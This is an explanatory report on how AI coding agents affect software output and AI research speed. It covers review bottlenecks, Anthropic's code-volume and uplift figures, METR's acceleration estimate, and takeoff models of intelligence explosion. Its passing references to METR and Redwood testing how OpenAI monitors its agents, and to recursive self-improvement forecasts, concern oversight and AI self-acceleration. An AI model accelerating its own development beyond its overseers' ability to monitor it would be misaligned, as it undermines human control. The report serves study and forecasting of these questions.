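AI coding tools can also make it easier to decide what to build. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said that product managers now build a demo first and may not start with a requirements document. According to QA Financial, Ryan Salva, a product director at Google, also says product managers can now build prototypes themselves, but he still considers writing specifications an important part of their job.

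This could work well in the gym example. An owner who tries the demo, cancels a class at the last minute and sees the credit come back will object at once, and two managers who disagree about the rule can each try their own version. But a demo reveals problems only in the situations someone tries. It may not occur to anyone to check what happens when two people on the waiting list accept the same place at the same moment.

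Agents could also reduce the need to coordinate by making teams smaller. If four people with agents can do the work of eight, the number of pairs who may need to coordinate falls from 28 to 6. Another interviewee said that engineers now work on every part of a product and sometimes no longer need to collaborate. Companies get this benefit only if they reorganise. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment after firms adopted agents, but the firms may have divided the same staff into smaller teams. Smaller teams also have fewer people who know the code well enough to review it.

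The evidence for this more hopeful view is weaker than the evidence that coordination holds teams back. Song and her co-authors measured longer merge times and more discussion, though with an old tool. The case for prototypes and smaller teams rests on arithmetic and individual accounts, not on measurements of whether teams settle disputes sooner. Companies could use their own task trackers to check whether requests wait less time for a decision, and whether finished features come back for changes less often, after product managers start building demos.

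Even a team that decides quickly needs enough worthwhile things to build. In a 2026 report quoted in iStart's *AI coding runs into real-world limits*, Bain warns that if engineers deliver code five times faster, the business side has to "generate demand at the same pace". Bain sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in saying this, but the problem seems real. Developers published far more new apps in the app stores, yet total app use did not rise.

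## Is the gap a delay or a lasting limit?

The gap between written code and finished software has four possible explanations. Organisations may still be adapting, in which case the gap will close as they do. There may be a human bottleneck that better coding tools can't remove, which will last until someone automates or redesigns the slow step. The other two possibilities are that the extra code has little value and people write it only because it now takes little effort, or that there is a shortage of worthwhile things to build. In either case, there isn't much missing output to recover.

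All four explanations predict that code will grow faster than releases, so we can only tell them apart by looking at where their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Unfinished work | Effect of adding reviewers | Early adopters compared with late ones, using the same AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bottleneck | Piles up at the slow step | More finished work, if review is the slow step | No lasting advantage |
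| Delay | Piles up, then clears | Helps less as companies adapt | More of the gain reaches finished work |
| Low-value code | Need not pile up | Little more worthwhile work | No lasting advantage |
| Limited demand | The list of requests gets shorter | Perhaps more releases, but no more use | No lasting advantage |

The explanations can also combine. Low-value changes still need review, for example, so they can hold up valuable ones.

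### Cheap code with no bottleneck

Suppose one person maintains an app and thinks of 60 possible changes each month, each of which takes four hours by hand. Ten are features worth 20 hours of the maintainer's time, two are features worth two hours, and 48 are small conveniences worth one hour, such as another colour scheme. By hand, only the first ten features are worth making. An agent cuts the time for each change to half an hour, which makes all 60 worth making. The maintainer publishes a new version after every five features.

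| Each month | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 10 | 60 |
| Features among them | 10 | 12 |
| Versions published | 2 | 2.4 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 30 |
| Value, in hours | 200 | 252 |

If all changes are the same size, the maintainer produces six times as much code but only 20% more releases. Releases per 100 changes fall from 20 to 4, even though no change waits for anyone. The maintainer is right to make the extra changes, since they take 25 hours and are worth 52. But total value rises by only 26%, so in this case the release count reflects the benefit much better than the amount of code does.

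Some work fits this description, such as the pull requests that METR's staff would not have written by hand. But the extra work doesn't look trivial at the company that set out to double its merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the number of feature pull requests there grew 2.1-fold and the number of bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, the researchers sorted pull requests partly by their titles, which AI often writes, and some of the fixes may repair faults that AI introduced. The researchers also say that none of these figures measures the value of the extra code.

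Review queues grew at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, so low-value code can't be the whole explanation there. The lone maintainer in the example has no review queue.

### Is there enough demand?

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has long been elastic, meaning that when software becomes cheaper or better, people buy so much more that total spending rises. If each product takes 20% less labour but customers want 50% more products, developer employment rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). TPRI says this has happened for decades.

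Past growth came partly from products that did new things, so it doesn't guarantee demand for more products of the same kind. The flat use of new phone apps could reflect limited demand or poor quality. But limited demand is a poor explanation for what happens inside companies before a product reaches customers. A company with too little to build would probably cut staff or leave reviewers idle, but Chen and Stratton found longer queues and no significant fall in employment.

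### The productivity J-curve

The case for a delay rests largely on the history of earlier technologies. Computers spread through American companies from the 1970s to the 1990s, but they raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work, trained staff and let more people make decisions. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because output dips while firms invest in new ways of working, then rises above its old level.

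Suppose a team of ten finishes 50 issues a month. It adopts agents that make everyone 10% faster, but assigns two people to build better automated tests for six months. The other eight finish 44 issues a month, so output falls by 12%. Once the tests are ready, reviewers can approve changes faster and the whole team finishes 65 a month. The team fell 36 issues behind during the six months, which it now makes up in about two and a half months. A researcher who stopped measuring after three months would conclude that agents reduce output, while one who measured again after a year would find a 30% gain. Part of the dip appears only because the new tests, though valuable, don't count as finished issues.

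McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, measured such a dip in manufacturing. They surveyed manufacturers with the US Census Bureau about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of each plant's performance. Productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used to produce it, was 1.33% lower for each additional standard deviation on an index of AI use.

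Plants that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it, so simply comparing them with non-adopters could hide some of the loss. The researchers tried to correct for this by using whether a plant named a shortage of AI skills as an obstacle to adoption. They estimate a loss of about 44% for plants whose decision depended on having those skills. That figure is much less certain than the existence of a dip, and in April 2025 McElheran and colleagues had put the loss at about 60 percentage points. The method also assumes that a skills shortage affects productivity only through AI, but managers who notice such a shortage may run better plants in other ways, which would exaggerate the loss.

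The dip seems to involve real disruption as well as accounting. Plants that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. At older plants, about half the productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before. Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, each standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But these gains were measured only at plants that survived, and McElheran and colleagues could not observe when the benefits began to exceed the costs.

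Software is similar in some ways. Pull requests waiting for review resemble half-finished goods, and old systems seem harder to adapt. At the company with the doubling target, developers produced 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

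The size and length of the manufacturing dip probably don't carry over to software. The AI in those plants mostly made predictions, for example about product defects, and using it could require rearranging machines, materials and workers. A software team can try a coding agent in an afternoon and stop using it the next day. Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out a fall in finished work anywhere near 44%. Even in the August version, where they found no significant gain, their estimates for finished issues and finished projects were small but positive.

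A J-curve also requires companies to make the investments that later raise productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms used AI in shallow ways, mainly through subscriptions. The typical firm had added little capital per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology. The researchers still think productivity figures have disappointed probably because gains take time to turn into revenue. Retraining and new working habits may not be counted as capital, but a firm that has only bought subscriptions has little reason to expect a later surge. The survey was not specific to software development.

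### Does more of the gain get through over time?

Later tools have produced more finished work, but it isn't clear that a larger share of the extra code reaches release. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with synchronous agents, but the gain in releases fell from 28% to 19% of the gain in commits. Subtracting the gains of people who adopted Docker, to remove possible bias, reverses the trend, and the share rises from zero to about 9%. The comparison is also between different people, who adopted the tools about three years apart.

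Part of the gap may be a delay. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose gradually after people adopted agents, as one would expect if code takes time to reach a published version. Their 30 weeks of data could therefore miss some of the eventual gain.

Chen and Stratton's company data show a clearer improvement between generations of tools, from essentially no extra finished issues with AI assistants to about 14% more with agents. Their second estimate for agents was higher than their first, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because the sample also changed.

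RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that the link between AI and time spent on valuable work turned positive in DORA's 2025 survey, as did the link between AI and throughput. This is evidence against the idea that AI users were doing more and more low-value work. The 2024 and 2025 surveys asked different people and measured AI adoption differently, so TechTarget's *Google DORA* goes too far in describing the previous year's delivery bottleneck as resolved. DORA offers a version of the delay explanation, in which teams have adapted to move faster but the systems around them have not yet caught up.

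If organisations are adapting, gains should grow with time since adoption. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests developers produced was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of AI use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. But over the same period, the models improved, AI took over much of the company's code review, and developers used AI far more. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

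The researchers tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of practice by checking whether output jumped after each major release. As a test, they added a fictitious release dated August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The method therefore could not distinguish the effect of a better model from that of the general rise in AI use.

Demirer and colleagues could better separate the effects of learning and better models by following people who all adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These developers' gain in commits fell and then levelled off under two earlier models, before jumping with Opus 4.5. Gradual learning would probably have produced a steadier rise, so they attribute most of the growth to better models. They also cite a study of Cursor in which users sent agents 44% more messages per week, mostly for complex tasks,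 after Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI model came out. But individual developers' commits are weak evidence of whether their organisations are getting better at finishing work.

AI is also moving into later stages of the process. Demirer and colleagues think this may narrow the gap, and Eastwood reports that they expect better AI to deal with the remaining bottlenecks. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and merges did double. Among the companies Chen and Stratton studied, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Adopting AI review tools doesn't seem to be enough if every change still has to wait for a person to review it.

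### Two projections to 2031

Woodruff reports that the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper ends with two simulations of the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its starting level. These figures correspond to average growth of about 10% and 35% a year.

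In Chen and Stratton's model, more drafts and worse drafts both add to reviewers' work, so faster coding helps less and less when review stays slow. The two simulations are best read as what-if scenarios about review, since neither predicts how fast review will improve.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the simulations require. A ceiling of 1.58 times the present output fits a process in which 63% of the work never gets faster (1 ÷ 1.58). Output can reach 4.4 times the present level only if no more than 23% of the work stays as slow as it is now. But the Microsoft developers surveyed before the pandemic spent 56% of their time on things other than writing, fixing, testing and reviewing code. If all of that took as long as before, even instant coding and review would raise output to only 1.8 times the present level. The higher projection therefore seems to also require faster decisions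 and less time in meetings, unless more code can substitute for some of that work. This is only a plausibility check, because Chen and Stratton's model is not Amdahl's law.

The lower projection may be too pessimistic about review, since some companies already let AI approve changes. But a company can also shorten review by checking less. Woodruff worries that managers who see the higher projection will cut checks, because on a dashboard this looks the same as a real improvement. If faults then reach users, some of the projected output will be worth little.

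Both projections also start from an estimated gain in finished work that is only borderline significant. As Woodruff describes them, they vary only the speed of review, so they don't test whether customers would want 4.4 times as much software. Five years is also a long time to hold any assumption about these tools fixed, since they went from autocomplete to agents that work alone in about three years.

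### What the data already rule out

The evidence best fits a bottleneck that companies can ease, probably alongside a good deal of low-value code. Agents seem to have increased the amount of finished work where older assistants did not, and two companies that moved much of their review to AI more than doubled their merges. Neither limited demand nor low-value code can fully explain the gap, because neither accounts for the longer queues and the movement of staff into review. A dip as deep as the one in manufacturing doesn't fit the company data either, though a milder delay is still possible.

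Chen and Stratton's data could test for a delay. Researchers could take companies that adopted agents a year apart and compare them in the same month, when both have the same models available. If the earlier adopters turn more of their extra pull requests into finished issues, adaptation matters. The researchers would have to allow for early adopters being better run from the start, for example by checking how many of their pull requests became finished work before they had agents.

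A company could find out whether slow review is holding back useful work or the extra code has little value by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers. It could then ask the people who requested each change whether they would have paid what it cost before AI. If those teams finish more changes that pass this test, review was holding back useful work. If they finish more changes but few pass, people wanted most of the queued work only because it was cheap. The company could also track approved requests that nobody has started. If that list shrinks and managers struggle to refill it, the main limit is now finding uses for software rather than making it.

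## How much has AI-written code sped up research inside AI companies?

AI companies report much larger increases in code than the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where lines of code rose by 44% after agents arrived. At Anthropic, the best-documented case, engineers each contribute more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, but METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

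### How Anthropic counts code and research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The company counts lines merged into production that its records attribute to Claude. People typed less than a fifth of the total, because those records have gaps and other programs produced some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders had earlier given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

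In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to the news site Infobae. If that multiple uses the same measure as the previous quarter's, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Large teams of agents could explain the jump, but so could a change in what the company counts. If Claude's share was only just over 90%, the remaining code per engineer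 would still be about four times the 2024 total. That is more than anyone types, so most of the remainder is presumably also machine-written.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 measures how independently AI works. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

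None of the work reached AL5, but Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. Steady improvement can produce such a steep rise without a sudden change in ability, because many similar tasks can pass the same threshold at about the same time. The 26% that Claude led doesn't measure speed. If those tasks took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In reality, people still supervise those tasks, and AI saves time on many of the others.

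### What METR found

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

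The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

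The acceleration is clearest in models that the public can't use. Scores for newer internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could believe this.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less.

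The 1.4 figure is also one of the few pieces of evidence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it mixes their models with everyone else's. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026, but they tested how the company monitors its agents, not the speed of its research. Epoch AI's counts of merged changes come from OpenAI's public Codex repository, which contains a coding product. Assuming that Anthropic's experience is typical would therefore be risky.

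METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that research also needs computing power for experiments. If AI helps researchers prepare twice as many experiments, the company has a strong reason to expand its capacity to run them. Tadepalli calculates that this expansion would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

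With total progress at 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast if it accounted for 80% of the extra speed, and about 1.4 times as fast if it accounted for just under half. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the gains from extra computing power, since AI would be the reason for buying it. But the difference matters a great deal for a company that can't get more computing power.

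Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion may therefore have stronger support than the public can see, but the published scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration.

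Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, the company said AI was well short of doubling the pace of progress. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the risk report's private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

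A factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

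### Why 45 times the code can go with twice the progress

The 45-fold figure compares the amount of code per engineer in one quarter with the amount in 2024. METR's figure compares how fast models improve now with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. Code is one input to that improvement, along with ideas, experiments and computing power. Some of the code goes into products and doesn't make the next model more capable. Code merged in September also can't have had much effect on the models METR could assess in October.

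### What eight times the code implies

Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, from the earlier eightfold rise in code. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend 50% of their time coding, that AI speeds up only coding, that a line of code is as useful as it was before, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. The 50% figure is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable.

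In the simplest version, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Researchers then keep splitting their time evenly between the two, and uplift is the square root of the increase in code, or 2.83.

For other values of σ, researchers move their time. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, uplift U and the increase in code M are

U = [0.5g^(σ − 1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

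If σ is 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, and an eightfold rise in code requires g to be about 23.3. Raising 23.3 to the power −0.5 gives 0.207. Halving that and adding 0.5 gives 0.604, and raising 0.604 to the power −2 gives an uplift of 2.75. With human effort fixed, the same elasticity would limit the gain to a factor of 2. Kwa's estimate can be higher because researchers spend the time they save on other work.

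The estimated uplift hardly changes if code is a good substitute. With σ at 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code with each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive, and uplift would be 2.91. The result is this stable only by mathematical coincidence, because near σ = 1, changing σ has almost no effect when code rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8.

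The coincidence disappears at 45. The next table applies Kwa's formulas to both figures.

| Elasticity σ | Code up 8 times: coding speed per hour | Share of time coding | Uplift | Code up 45 times: coding speed per hour | Share of time coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 | 550 times | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 | 45 times | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 | 23 times | 96% | 12.2 |

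Even the eightfold figure needs some adjustment. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than code for major experiments, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, as in METR's 2025 trial, it falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. If AI makes other research work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

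Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, whom Kwa quotes, thinks the argument relies too heavily on one measure. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise amounts to roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's simplest model, uplift would be only about 1.6.

Readers of the post raised similar doubts. One, who uses agents to develop software, said their team could now test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before. Another thought that most of Anthropic's new code probably went into products such as Claude Code, which would make commercial sense but not speed up research. Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well and infers that extra code must be quite valuable. A reader argued that someone who starts by assuming extra code has little value could equally infer that researchers spend too much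 time producing it.

Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Kwa points out that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and that later models were not much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the growth. But this doesn't answer the objection about low-value code, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

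That objection is much stronger for a 45-fold rise. Kwa converts uplift into overall progress with a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for computing power. An uplift of 2.8 would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. An uplift of 6.7 would make it about 2.8 times as fast, near the top of the range that METR considers plausible. If σ is 0.5, a 45-fold rise is compatible with progress being twice as fast, but researchers would have to code 550 times as fast and spend only 4% of their time coding. It seems more likely that much of the growth since spring 2026 is code that does little for research, or reflects a change in how code is counted. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how its researchers spend their time, and by checking how many lines an AI can delete from old and new code without changing what the programs do.

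### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled its research teams on Slack, and 130 people chose to respond. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question concerned projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the result plausible but expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

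Self-reported gains had been smaller with earlier models. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan cites an earlier Anthropic system card (a report published with a new model) in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. In METR's wider survey, people reported a median gain of 2x in the value of their work for March 2026, half the gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported. But Anthropic's employees had access to a model that most outsiders could not use.

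METR had already criticised a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. If the only options were 2 and 4, for example, a group whose typical gain was 3 would appear to have one or the other. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

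The March poll had a larger sample, but that doesn't help if people misjudge their own gains, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial. Staff could also overestimate or underestimate their gains, since someone who has used agents every day for a year may no longer remember how long the work took by hand.

### How a laboratory differs from a software firm

Faster coding should speed up AI research more than it speeds up software releases at an ordinary firm, partly because much experiment code is disposable. A researcher may run a script once to see whether a training method works and then delete it, so nobody has to maintain it or make it handle every unusual case. Experiments also usually have no outside customer to satisfy, and they can be useful even when the method fails.

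Many experiments also produce a number that quickly shows whether a change helped, so an agent can keep trying without waiting for a person. Anthropic tests this by giving each new model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training.

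Agents also did well on a larger problem of this kind, in which Anthropic asked them to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling for performance. A group of agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

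Choosing what to try is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models suggest alternatives. A separate copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In a similar test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the copy rated the models' suggestions better in only about 20% of cases.

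A laboratory still has much in common with a software firm. Anthropic sells products and maintains a large shared codebase, and it reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. Line counts may also measure this ordinary engineering better than research, because they cover only merged code, and many disposable research scripts are never merged.

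Computing power may be the scarcest resource in an AI lab, whereas most software teams rarely have to ration it. Suppose a research team can write the code for 60 experiments a week and has enough computing power to run 100. With AI, it can write the code for 480, but it can still run only 100, so eight times as much code produces 1.67 times as many experiments. The team can gain more by choosing the most promising 100, which takes judgement, or by using agents to reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each needs 20% less, the team can run 125.

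## How should forecasts convert faster coding into faster AI research?

Forecasters often estimate how long a stretch of AI progress would take without AI's help, then divide by how much AI speeds it up. *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the widely read AI 2027 scenario, used a version of this method. If people alone would need ten years and AI doubles the pace, the stretch takes five. Using Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code as the speed-up would give a forecast of less than three months.

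### From lines of code to AI progress

Code volume is the number of lines a team produces. Coding speed is how much useful programming someone does in an hour. Research output is everything a researcher accomplishes, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI improves with AI's help than without it.

Suppose a laboratory's researchers start producing eight times as many lines. The table converts this into AI progress using simple assumptions.

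| Quantity | Assumption behind the conversion | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code volume | | 8 times |
| Coding speed | AI's programs are 1.6 times as long, and researchers still spend half their time coding | 5 times |
| Research output per person | Coding and other work have equal weight, with an elasticity of 1 | 2.2 times |
| Software progress | Research labour and computing power have equal weight, with an elasticity of 1 | 1.5 times |
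| AI progress overall | Half of progress comes from growth in computing power, which continues as before | 1.25 times |

The formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt contains only labour and computing power for research, so it may describe only software progress (better algorithms, data and training methods) rather than overall progress. In that case, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, not 1.8 times.

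The 50% share for software comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. That share also means that if computing power stopped growing, software would have to progress twice as fast to keep AI improving at its old pace.

### How the AI Futures Project does the conversion

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, introduced its current model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). As AI improves, it can do a growing share of coding tasks, and people do the rest. The model combines their work into a total amount of coding labour, L, with a discount for many workers or agents working in parallel. Coding labour and computing power for experiments, C, then determine how many useful experiments the laboratory gets through:

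X = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ represents the bottleneck. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Kwa simplifies this model, gives the group's median for ρ as about −0.15. That is an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, which makes labour and computing power slight complements, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a limited amount. The group is very unsure of that limit, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

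The last step brings in research judgement, T, which is skill at choosing what to try. Software efficiency, S, measures how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, and it grows at the rate

dS/dt = T × X × S^(1 − β)

where β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Because T multiplies everything else, doubling the quality of research judgement doubles progress even if the number of experiments stays the same. This lets the model forecast very fast progress despite its bottleneck. But researchers develop judgement partly by seeing how experiments turn out, so a shortage of experiments might hold back judgement too.

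The group also uses coding speed to forecast when AI will fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without AI, and that this gain doubles every five months. He puts full automation at about 20 times their speed without AI, a gain of 19. Reaching it would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If engineers were only 1.5 times as fast in August, the date would be five months later. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

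The growth rate therefore matters more than the present level, but the evidence for it is poor. That evidence relies heavily on polls of Anthropic's staff, and the spring 2026 poll seems to have been about total output, not coding speed. Kokotajlo calculates from the polls that the gain doubles about every three and a half months, but he uses five months, partly because other researchers think the gain grows more slowly.

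### Davidson and Houlden's feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden start where AI has already automated all AI research. They assume that a laboratory can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Leaving out constants, their equations are

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β), with R = L^α × C^(1 − α) and L proportional to S

Here R is research effort, and λ discounts work done in parallel. Better software increases the productivity of the AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Computing power stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, so α, the weight on labour, is the only parameter that sets how much computing power limits research.

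With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5 (30^0.5). Together, these changes make progress about 15 times as fast, although total thinking rises 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements. At 8 times the speed, software that used to double in efficiency every three months would double every 11 days.

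Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r = λα/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research labour done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, their median estimate, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes about 5% longer. They started from 1.4, an estimate based on image-recognition software, raised it to 4 to include other kinds of improvement, then cut it to 1.2, mostly because computing power would no longer be growing. A modest error in any of these steps could mean that r is actually below 1.

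Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### Ten times the labour with the same computing power

Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour but no more computing power for experiments. The next table applies the elasticity formula to this case. The last column assumes that software accounts for half of overall progress and that computing power for training keeps growing as before.

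| Elasticity | Software progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Overall AI progress with 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2.7 times |

The highest and lowest figures for software progress differ by a factor of 3.4 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 24 with 100 times. An error that hardly affects this year's forecast could therefore determine the result of a forecast about full automation.

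The result also depends on how much weight a model gives labour. METR's simplified model has an elasticity of 1 but gives labour only 12–35% of the combined weight, so ten times the labour makes software progress 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. The speedup is this small partly because the weights already include the discount for parallel work.

### The evidence on substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company should buy much more computing power per employee if labour and computing power are good substitutes, but only a little more if they are complements.

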